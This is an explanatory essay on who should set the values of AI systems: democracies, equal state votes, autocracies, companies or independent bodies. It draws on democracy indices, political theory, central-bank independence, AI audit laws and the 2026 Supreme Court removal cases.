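The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy because checks on the president weakened, including those from the legislature, and not because of its elections. Its liberal democracy score fell by 24% in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries, according to the V-Dem Institute. V-Dem rates election quality only in years with a national election, so its next report will be the first to cover an election held in Trump's second term, the midterms in which his party lost Congress. The country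 is also close to the boundary for liberal democracy, and counting its 343 million people as living in one would raise the share of the world's population that does from 7% to about 11%.

"Autocracy" in this classification includes both closed autocracies, where people cannot vote out their government, and electoral autocracies, where they sometimes do. Gambians voted out Yahya Jammeh in 2016 after his 22 years in power, although he left only when neighbouring countries sent troops. The share of people who cannot vote out their government is therefore between 28% and 74%, depending on how unfair an election has to be before a ruler can safely ignore it.

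### Is India a democracy?

India's classification has a very large effect on the total. The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies* reports that V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) traces the change to lower ratings for the independence of India's election authority, the fairness of its elections and especially for freedom of expression, the media and civil society. Another dataset, the Lexical Index, still counts India as a democracy. In 2024, Indian voters took away Prime Minister Narendra Modi's parliamentary majority and left him dependent on coalition partners, which suggests that they can still punish a government.

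V-Dem's four groups contain about 8.3 billion people, of whom 6.1 billion live in autocracies. Counting India, with its 1.4 billion people, as a democracy would leave 4.7 billion in autocracies, or about 57%. Nord and colleagues also list 21 countries whose scores are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side. Indonesia and Mexico, with roughly 400 million people between them, are the largest of these that V-Dem counts as autocracies. Counting them as democracies too would reduce the share to about 52%, still a narrow majority, though some countries that V-Dem counts as democracies, such as Nigeria, are close enough to the line that they could count as autocracies instead.

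Two other organisations publish comparable ratings. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and labels countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm, scores countries out of ten in its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026).

| | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the highest group | 7% (liberal democracy) | 21% (Free) | 6.6% (full democracy) |
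| People in any kind of democracy | 26% | No equivalent group | 45% |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |

Counting India as a democracy raises V-Dem's figure from 26% to 43%, so India explains most of the gap between V-Dem and EIU. EIU may have reused its 2024 population shares for 2025. The figures are identical, although seven countries changed group and France's promotion should have added nearly a percentage point to the full democracies' share.

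India also accounts for most of the fall that Freedom House reports. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) says the share of people in Free countries dropped from 46% to 21% in two decades. India lost its Free status in 2020, according to *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). If it had kept that status, the share would be about 38%.

Freedom House's *India* calls the country a multiparty democracy and gives it 31 points out of 40 for political rights but 31 out of 60 for civil liberties. In terms of the restraint condition, Indian voters have a fair chance of punishing what they discover but a poorer chance of discovering it. These chances matter more for AI values than whether India is called a democracy. In 2024, a minister threatened Google over Gemini's answer about Modi. Indians could vote two months later, but by then Gemini had stopped answering their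 questions about the election.

### Have the experts become too gloomy?

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for a worldwide decline in democracy using measures that depend less on experts' judgement, such as how well ruling parties do in elections. They found little sign of it over the past decade, which fits their warning that experts may have grown more pessimistic. But rulers may have learned to weaken opponents in ways that election results don't show, for instance by pressing newspaper owners to dismiss critical editors.

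V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested their experts for growing pessimism and found no evidence of it. They also argued that indicators that look objective also depend on judgement. A count of journalists killed for their work, for example, requires someone to decide why each one died. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* adds that Little and Meng themselves do not consider their index an adequate yearly measure of democracy. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng accept that both explanations may be partly true.

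Their disagreement is about how much democracy has declined, which affects some of these figures more than others. The 28% in closed autocracies is fairly secure, because classifying a country like China, whose leader does not face rival parties in an election, doesn't depend on how pessimistic the experts are. The 46% in electoral autocracies is less secure, because it includes countries such as India that V-Dem has downgraded partly on softer evidence. Still, counts of lost elections would take years to reflect something like a government slanting chatbots.

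### If only democracies decide

One response is to let democracies set AI values for everyone, because they at least answer to voters. Together they govern about a quarter of the world's people on V-Dem's figures, or 43% if India is counted as a democracy. Even these shares overstate accountability, because each government answers only to its own voters. The American government, which has authority over most of the leading developers outside China, answers to about 4% of the world's people.

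In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined who ought to have a vote on a decision. A popular answer is everyone the decision affects, but whom it affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. He knew this was impractical, so he considered two substitutes, limiting what a state may do to outsiders and making it compensate those it harms.

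Others hold that only people subject to a state's laws are entitled to a vote there. On this view, a woman in Lagos has no claim to a vote in American elections, because American law does not bind her. But if American law determines what her chatbot will refuse, she lives with the result just as an American does. Her complaint is weaker if she can switch to a model with different values, as Steingrüber and Baum argued about coercion in general, and stronger if every good model comes from the same country.

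The restraint condition predicts that elected governments will be careless with outsiders. For example, the government that values office at 100 could gain 10 by slanting AI systems. If the slant harms only foreigners, there may be a 0.5 chance that someone discovers it, but perhaps only a 0.02 chance that voters then remove the government. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, which is less than the gain of 10, so the government goes ahead.

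Democracies' record fits this prediction fairly well. American law generally requires intelligence agencies to get an individual warrant to intercept Americans' communications, but not those of foreigners abroad. Even Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, opposed mass surveillance only when it targeted Americans. Freedom House reports that the US government abruptly cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes in 2025 and that European countries had sharply cut their funding for democracy abroad. The people who lost most from these cuts could not vote in any of the countries that made them.

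Sharing interests with insiders gives outsiders some protection. A developer that fixes a dangerous fault for its American customers usually fixes it for everyone, and an AI slanted towards the president would annoy many Americans as well as foreigners. The protection fails where interests diverge, as they do over surveillance, weapons and trade.

### If every government has an equal say

Another response is to treat all governments alike, as the United Nations General Assembly does by giving each state one vote. This protects small countries from large ones. But if each of the 179 countries and territories in V-Dem's data had one vote, autocracies would hold 92 of them, a narrow majority. That number could range from 84 to 105, depending on how one codes borderline cases.

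The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is one example of how this could work. Russia proposed it, and in 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start drafting, against the wishes of the United States and most of Europe. The treaty allows governments to ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in Turkey includes insulting the president. But democracies did obtain a right to refuse requests that aim to punish people for their political opinions.

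Autocracies also disagree with each other. When EIU looked for a link between democratic decline and voting with China at the UN General Assembly, it found no statistically significant relationship between China's votes and those of the G77, a group of 134 mostly developing countries, most of which are not democracies. A body with an autocratic majority would not necessarily adopt China's view of what a chatbot may say.

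The deeper problem is that an unelected ruler can speak for his people fairly well only on matters where he wants what they want. He has good reason to demand models that work in their language and to resist foreign developers who charge too much. But he is the wrong person to speak for them on whether a chatbot should describe his record accurately or help with a petition against him. Ely's reason for not letting incumbents control the rules for removing them applies even more strongly to a ruler nobody elected.

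### Do autocracies respond to their people?

A defender of autocracy could reply that elections are only a means of making governments serve people, and that some governments do so without elections. The evidence for this is mixed.

Selectorate theory gives a reason for doubt. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every leader wants to keep power and must satisfy a winning coalition, the group whose support he needs. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in an autocracy it may be a few hundred generals and party officials.

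Suppose a leader has $1 billion and can either build a water system worth $100 to every citizen or give the money to his coalition. If the coalition has 1,000 members, each would get $1 million, so he pays them instead of building the water system. If the same leader had a coalition of 50 million, each member would get only $20, so they would prefer the water system. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone challenged the theory's statistical support in 2008, arguing that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from other features of democracy. The theory's proponents replied with new tests that they said still supported it.

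In 2005, Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs distinguished "coordination goods", such as a free press and the right to assemble, from other public goods, such as roads and primary schools. Autocrats restrict coordination goods, which help people organise against them. They can safely provide many other public goods, and a growing economy helps them stay in power. An AI system that teaches algebra is one of these safer goods. Explaining how to organise a strike makes an AI system a coordination good, so the theory predicts that autocrats will spend heavily on AI but restrict that use.

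In a study published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested what makes Chinese officials respond by posting requests for help claiming welfare on the websites of 2,103 county governments. About a third answered a plain request. Counties answered considerably more often when the writer hinted that people might act together, or threatened to complain to a higher level of government. Saying that the writer was a loyal, long-standing Communist Party member made no clear difference.

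A reply rate of one third is not negligible for officials who face no competitive election. When Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed American state legislators in 2008 asking for help registering to vote, a little more than half replied, though that request is easier to meet and more rewarding for a politician.

The two threats that worked in China are less useful against a government that sets AI values. Complaining to a superior works against a county official, but nobody above the national internet regulator or the party leadership would welcome the complaint. Collective action can work against national leaders too. In late 2022, protests against China's pandemic restrictions spread across several cities, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though the policy was already failing. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, Chinese chatbots refused to help with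 organising people more often than they refused any other kind of help. If people come to rely on such systems, the state's AI values will weaken collective action, which is one of the few things that make the state respond.

Broader comparisons don't favour autocracies either. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More Autocracies Worldwide* presents an index of 137 countries, 56% of them autocracies, and concludes that autocratic rule rarely leads to better government. Autocracies were more prone to corruption and worse at making policy by consensus. The index leaves out long-established democracies, so the comparison is not simply between rich countries and poor ones. But it relies on expert judgement, as V-Dem's does, and its averages hide exceptions. EIU names China and the Gulf states as autocracies where businesses face notably little risk, though a government that keeps investors happy may still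 ignore its citizens.

### Do people in China support their government?

When researchers ask Chinese people directly, more than 90% say they support the government, though they may be afraid to give any other answer. If they mean it, outsiders have little right to claim that the government doesn't represent them.

A list experiment lets people answer without revealing what they think. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people must support the party, although the researchers can't tell who does.

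Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found in 2019 that Chinese respondents overstated their support for the regime by about 25 percentage points when asked directly. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that support for the party fell from over 90% under direct questioning to between 50% and 70% in list experiments, where respondents say only how many statements they agree with. They consider even this an upper limit, since some respondents may still not feel safe. It could also be too low, because respondents make counting mistakes, and some may undercount to avoid any hint of agreeing with the sensitive statement.

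Even 50% is a lot of support. By comparison, only 38% of voters in the early CBS exit poll of November 2026 approved of President Trump, though disapproving of a president isn't the same as opposing a whole political system. The Chinese government probably doesn't rule only by fear, but it probably doesn't have nearly everyone's support either.

Sincere support also depends on what people know. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past China's internet filters. Most of those who received only the software didn't use it to read foreign news. Others were also encouraged to read it for a few months, partly through quizzes with rewards. They kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and came to trust their government less. A government that sets AI values can therefore influence the opinions it later cites as proof of public support.

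### What makes a government legitimate without elections?

John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal societies should treat some undemocratic societies, which he called decent, as equals. A decent people does not attack its neighbours, respects basic human rights and has laws sincerely meant to serve the common good. It need not give each person a vote, but it must consult its members through groups that represent them, allow dissent and make officials give dissenters a serious answer. His example was an imaginary country, Kazanistan.

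On this standard, a decent government could set AI values at home, and other governments should listen to its views on values that cross borders. A real Kazanistan is harder to find. A state does not allow the dissent that Rawls requires if its content rule leads developers to refuse help with lawful petitions. Singapore is a better candidate. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy and EIU as a flawed democracy, and its SEA-LION models serve speakers of neighbouring countries' languages. But Singapore requires a police permit even for most one-person protests, so whether it counts as decent is also open to dispute.

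Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan object that Rawls extends tolerance to peoples when individuals need protection from their own leaders. This objection is powerful for AI values, because a citizen who wants an honest answer about her president gains nothing if foreigners respect her government's right to withhold it. Rawls could reply that his list of human rights protects her from the worst treatment, and that outsiders who impose more have often done harm. But supplying a chatbot that answers her question is a much milder intervention than the ones that made him cautious.

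Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wrote about global institutions instead of peoples. In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), they rejected the idea that an institution is legitimate because states have agreed to it, since many governments do not represent their citizens and weak states often can't afford to refuse. They also thought that a worldwide democracy was out of reach. In its place, they proposed several tests:

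- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not take part in serious violations of human rights.
- It brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not.
- It does roughly what it claims to do, by the procedures it claims to follow.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to challenge its conduct and its aims.

If the American government imposed AI values on the world through its developers, it would fail the first test unless other democracies agreed. An assembly with one vote per state might pass that test but fail the second if its members used the assembly to help each other find dissidents. The third test compares an institution with real alternatives, as Demsetz advocated.

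The final test offers some help to people in autocracies, even without a vote. If a standard for AI values is public, a journalist in exile can test models against it and publish what she finds. Under the restraint condition, this makes detection more likely but does nothing to ensure punishment. Buchanan and Keohane rely on democratic states and independent organisations to act on the information, so people in autocracies must hope that voters elsewhere will act on their behalf.

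### The case for a lead by democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known case for putting democracies in charge in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Because AI could also improve propaganda and surveillance, he doesn't assume it will favour freedom. He therefore proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. He hopes the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to compete.

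Amodei has an obvious interest in this, because his company is based in the leading democracy and sells to its government, and limits on Chinese chips hold back its competitors. He may still be right, and he asks for the right kind of comparison. If democracies hold back, autocracies will probably build the most capable systems instead. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused some political requests even about foreign democracies, where no Chinese official had any stake, so a developer's caution at home can affect users abroad.

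Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, replied the same month that the plan rests on a delusion. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people, so a race to build them would end with the systems in charge rather than any state. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state has reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it believes the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Both objections are about the safety of the race, so someone could accept them and still agree that democracies would set better values.

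The case for an entente assumes that its members will remain democracies and behave like them. By V-Dem's latest figures, a coalition of liberal democracies would exclude the United States, and with it most of the leading Western developers. In February 2026 the American government threatened Amodei's company for refusing to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei had already written that democracies need limits on how they use AI against their own people, but the entente would give them a military lead first and rely on their institutions to set those limits.

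People outside the coalition would have to rely on its goodwill. Amodei thinks shared benefits would win them over, and a coalition that needs allies has reason to be generous, but it would have less reason once its lead was secure. Freedom House notes that in 2025 the US government stopped condemning fraudulent elections abroad, which makes it harder to assume that the US would use a lead to promote democracy.

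A lead by democracies could still be the best available option. Democracies have courts, newspapers and opposition parties that can expose what their governments do with AI, and China has nothing comparable. These checks may mean that democracies would distort AI values less than China would, but they don't give the other three-quarters of the world any say in those values.

### Would companies serve these people better?

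A foreign company doesn't need to win elections or keep anyone in power in Cairo or Hanoi, so someone there who wants to read about her government's failures may do better with a chatbot from California than with one her government has approved. Pan and Xu's tests support this, since the American models rarely refused their questions about Chinese politics.

The company stays independent of a government only while it has little to lose in that country. Suppose it earns 100 there and has a 50% chance of being banned if it refuses to censor. Refusing then has an expected cost of 50. If 5% of users would leave over the censorship, complying costs 5, so the company complies. If it had no revenue, staff or offices in the country, it would lose nothing by refusing.

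Technology companies have behaved much as this predicts. Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006, stopped in 2010 after a cyberattack, and lost most of its Chinese users. In September 2021, on the day voting began in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app that told Russians which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

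A company can avoid this pressure by staying out of a country, but its services are then hard to reach there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so people there have to get around both the state's filters and the company's own restrictions. Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that few would make the effort without encouragement. Even a foreign model does not entirely escape the state's influence, because it learns from what state media publish, as Waight and colleagues showed.

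Users in autocracies have no vote in AI companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic say their missions are to benefit humanity, but Egyptians cannot remove a director for neglecting them, and customers in poor countries have little leverage over a company. People in autocracies sometimes benefit from other people's influence. In 2018, more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Dragonfly, the company's secret plan for another censored search engine in China. Members of Congress also questioned Google about the plan, and the next year Google said it had ended the project. The staff and politicians who stopped it were almost all outside China, and they could act only because someone had leaked the plan to journalists.

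Models that anyone can download partly limit a government's control over AI values, because neither a government nor a developer can withdraw copies people already have. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the Chinese version avoided, and published the result. A person in Beijing with suitable hardware can run it without permission, though doing so may be illegal. But the Chinese government can use the same method to make an American model avoid those questions, and offer it free to everyone else.

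## Can independent bodies and fixed rules reduce the conflict that elections leave?

Even where voters can remove a government, each new government has much the same interest in AI values as the last. Democracies have sometimes dealt with such conflicts by taking a decision away from politicians, and the best-studied case is monetary policy. Low interest rates raise spending and employment fairly quickly, while the inflation they cause tends to come later, so a government that sets rates is tempted to cut them before an election. William Nordhaus described this cycle in 1975. Richard Nixon, for example, had pressed the Federal Reserve chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election.

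### Why politicians gave up control of interest rates

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that governments would have this problem even without elections. Robert Barro, whose model of officeholders underlies the restraint condition, turned their idea into a simple model with David Gordon in 1983. Inflation raises employment only if it is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages. Suppose each percentage point of surprise inflation is worth 4 to the government, which in this model wants what the public wants, and that inflation has a cost that grows with its square. The government's payoff is

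4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)²

If everyone expects no inflation, the government does best by creating 4% inflation, for a payoff of 16 − 8 = 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% from the start. The government still chooses 4%, because a lower rate would reduce employment, and it ends up with −8. It would have got 0 if it could have committed to zero inflation.

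In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A central banker who gives inflation twice as much weight as the public does would choose 2%. People would expect 2%, and the public's loss would fall from 8 to 2. Rogoff did not recommend appointing the strongest opponent of inflation, because such a person would do too little to soften a recession.

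Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

Other economists doubted that independence had caused the difference. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation got both low inflation and an independent bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they allowed for differences such as openness to trade. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that making a central bank independent reduced inflation most in countries with middling checks on politicians, because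 governments under weak checks could ignore the law granting independence and those under strong checks had less bad policy to correct. Turkey's central bank was legally independent, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors in under two years. The bank cut interest rates as he wished while prices were rising, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

### Where the comparison fails

AI values have no equivalent of a central bank's inflation target. Most people accept that target, and statisticians measure inflation every month. If inflation is 6% and the target is 2%, anyone can see that the bank has missed it without reading its internal papers. An independent body told to secure neutrality would have to decide what neutrality is, and its critics could not easily prove it wrong.

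Rogoff's remedy also requires knowing the direction of politicians' bias. All governments are tempted to allow too much inflation, so a central banker with the opposite bias helps under any of them. The remedy might work for surveillance, where a civil liberties lawyer could offset the interests of whichever party runs the police. It would not work for an AI's answers to political questions, because an appointee who offsets a Republican government's bias would add to a Democratic government's.

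Governments also have less reason to give up control of AI values than of monetary policy. In Barro and Gordon's model of monetary policy, the government is better off when a rule binds it. A government that slants a chatbot benefits while other people bear the harm, so it will accept a limit mainly if it expects to be in opposition soon.

The comparison works better for narrow questions. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses to help with a lawful petition, and whether it refuses more often when the petition criticises the government. An independent body could have a target for these refusals, even if nobody can write one for fairness in general.

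### Mapmakers, citizens and auditors

Other designs limit politicians' role in decisions where they have a stake. Independent commissions draw electoral maps, citizens chosen by lot study a question and vote on it, and private firms inspect companies under a licence or a contract. The independence of these groups depends on who chooses them, pays them and can overrule them.

| | Who chooses the members | Who pays | Who can override it |
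|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve Board | The president, with the Senate's consent, for 14-year terms | The Federal Reserve, from its own income | Congress, by changing the law |
| California's redistricting commission | State auditors screen applicants, legislative leaders strike some out, a lottery picks eight, and those eight pick six more | The state | Voters |
| British Columbia's citizens' assembly | A lottery, under a chair the government appointed | The provincial government | The government, which set the terms of the referendum, and voters |
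| Licensed private regulators (a proposal) | The government grants licences, and each company picks a licence holder | The regulated company | The government |
| Illinois's AI auditors | The AI developer | The AI developer | The attorney general, who decides whether to act on a violation |

California's redistricting commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs at least three votes from each group. Under the legislature's previous map, only one of the state's 53 congressional seats changed party in the five elections from 2002 to 2010. In 2012, the first election under the commission's map, three sitting Republicans lost to Democrats. California also introduced a new primary system that year, so the commission may not explain the whole change. But Jamie Carson, Michael Crespin and Ryan Williamson found that US House elections from 1972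 to 2012 were more competitive where commissions or courts had drawn the districts.

Such a commission is still vulnerable to what other states do. California's Democrats answered Texas's new map in 2025 by asking voters to set aside the commission's congressional map until after the 2030 election, and about 64% agreed. Those voters decided that neutrality put them at too great a disadvantage while another state was drawing its map for one party, though few of them thought the commission's districts were unfair. A country that stopped its own officials from influencing AI systems might face the same argument if a rival government did not stop its officials.

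A body that needs votes from both parties could protect AI values against a slant toward one party, since the other party would block it. Such a body would do little about interests the parties share, such as having an obedient model for the army.

Choosing people by lot deals with those shared interests more directly, because someone who serves for a year has no ministry to run or seat to defend. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 residents to study its voting system, a subject on which every elected politician has a conflict of interest. They voted 146 to 7 for a more proportional system. The government had let the residents choose the proposal but kept control of the threshold for adopting it, which it set at 60%, so the proposal failed with 57.7% of the referendum vote.

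In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them online. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on the company's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. But the participants never met to discuss the principles. Anthropic also filtered their proposals, turned them into training instructions and was free to ignore the result. A government that ran the same exercise would have the same powers over it.

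### Who pays the inspector?

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that private regulators compete to oversee companies. The government would set an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars or no unjustified discrimination in hiring, and license regulators that show their methods achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The scheme is meant to supply technical skill that legislatures lack while keeping democratic control, which industry standards don't provide. Both writers had a stake in how AI is regulated, since Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time and Clark worked for Anthropic.

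Their design does much less about a government's conflict of interest, because the government still sets the outcome that private regulators must deliver. If it asks for chatbots that never undermine national unity, regulators will compete to deliver them. But the government has to state the outcome, which makes a self-serving demand easier to spot than one made in a phone call to a developer.

Letting companies choose their own regulator creates another problem, since they may prefer a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For half of the more than 400 factories in their experiment, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than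 those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These audits are compulsory, unlike those promised in the White House accord. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but the law adds some safeguards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor may have no other financial tie to the developer and that the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may still hope for next year's contract, however.

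Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that developers need only publish a "high-level" summary of the audit, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of that revenue.

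California has chosen a voluntary approach. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither Illinois nor California has results to measure yet, because the Illinois audits start in 2028 and SB 813 takes effect in January.

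These laws treat the developer as the party with the conflict of interest, and their auditors check whether the developer has complied with state law. The laws could still help with the government's conflict, because a profession of auditors with access to models could make the missing comparison between the version an agency buys and the public one. Someone other than that agency would have to commission the work.

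### A rule written before anyone knows who will win

Buchanan trusted rules more than officials. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), he and Geoffrey Brennan argued that people choose fair rules more readily behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they do not know whom the rules will favour. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), Buchanan and Roger Congleton argued that laws should treat everyone alike so that a majority cannot use them to take from a minority.

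Suppose a party gains 10 when it slants official AI systems and loses 15 when its opponents do. If it expects to govern half the time, allowing slanting brings it an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so it should support a ban. If it expects to govern 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so it should oppose one. Its expected gains and losses are equal at 60%. Such rules are therefore easiest to adopt where power changes hands often, and a ruler who expects to stay for life gains nothing from them.

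A general rule for AI values might read:

> A public authority may not require or ask an AI system to favour or disfavour anyone because of their party or their opinion of the government, or to refuse help with lawful political activity. The authority must publish every instruction it gives a developer about what a system says or refuses. Any change to this rule takes effect only after the next presidential election.

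Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" would probably break this rule because it singles out ideas that his opponents support, while the budget office's more even-handed version would probably comply. The rule would also forbid a Democratic president to order that chatbots decline to criticise diversity programmes. Neither president could order chatbots to refuse help with protests in general, because such an order favours whoever is in power, even though it treats both parties alike.

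A harder case is a Democratic president who requires official chatbots to follow the scientific consensus on climate change. More Republicans than Democrats would dislike the answers, but the rule allows the instruction because it doesn't name a party. A Republican successor could do the same with a subject on which the official facts suit his side. Requiring equally favourable answers would close this loophole but would be worse, since a chatbot would have to describe an honest politician and a corrupt one in the same terms. The requirement to publish instructions helps because opponents can at least read the order and argue about it.

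The rule also does nothing about surveillance. A second general rule could require a warrant whenever an AI system does something for which an officer would need one. It would apply to both parties, but it would leave agencies free to analyse the location records they now buy without a warrant. The military would also want an exception to publication, because some of its instructions would reveal to an enemy how its systems behave. That exception would cover the uses where the military's own interest is greatest.

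Delaying changes until after an election has a precedent. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which Madison proposed in 1789 and the states ratified in 1992, prevents any change to the pay of members of Congress from taking effect until voters have elected a new House. The delay weakens the conflict but doesn't remove it, because most members who vote for a pay rise can expect to be re-elected and receive it. A president's future is less certain, especially two years before an open contest.

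Congress could pass the rule on AI values as an ordinary law, but a later Congress could repeal it, including its delay clause. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but it needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Federal judges, whom presidents nominate, would also have to decide what counts as favouring someone.

### Whom can voters blame?

Independent bodies weaken one argument for preferring the state to a company, which is that voters can remove a government. Voters cannot remove a central banker, a judge or an auditor. If an independent body sets AI values badly, voters may have no more power over it than over the trustees of an AI company.

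Central banking offers a partial solution. Since 1997 the British government has set the inflation target while the Bank of England has decided how to meet it, so voters can still punish politicians for choosing a bad target. The same division for AI values would leave the most important part of the conflict in place, because a government can favour itself when it chooses the target. An outside body that set the target would be more impartial but might know less and act more slowly, which is Vermeule's trade-off again. An independent body could still give people the impartial second look that Abiri calls for at decisions they dispute, without writing the rules itself.

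The US Supreme Court endorsed a strong version of the accountability objection in June 2026. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and said that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

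Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, people would not know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." He added that officials who are free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch offered some support from the history of the 1935 case. William Humphrey, the commissioner in that case, was a former congressman, not a neutral expert. He seems to have got the job through party loyalty and his connections to timber companies that the FTC had investigated, so he may have been an early example of regulatory capture.

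Roberts's argument works best when the president can run again and voters are willing to base their votes on the decision, which is seldom true of AI values. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought protection from dismissal had kept agencies from rewarding a president's allies and punishing his enemies. Without it, she noted, a president can defeat a requirement that an agency have members from both parties by dismissing the ones he dislikes. Gorsuch agreed with the result but was uneasy that the president can now effectively exercise all of these agencies' powers. Congress has let them write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law.

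The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). So if Congress created a federal AI commission that could issue binding rules or sue developers, the president could probably dismiss its members too. Voters would know whom to blame, but the commission would answer to the president even though it was meant to protect AI values from his interests.

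The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection against removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept out of political control. Future exceptions may need a similar historical precedent, and it is hard to think of one for an AI commission. So the comparison with central banks fails in American law as well as in economics.

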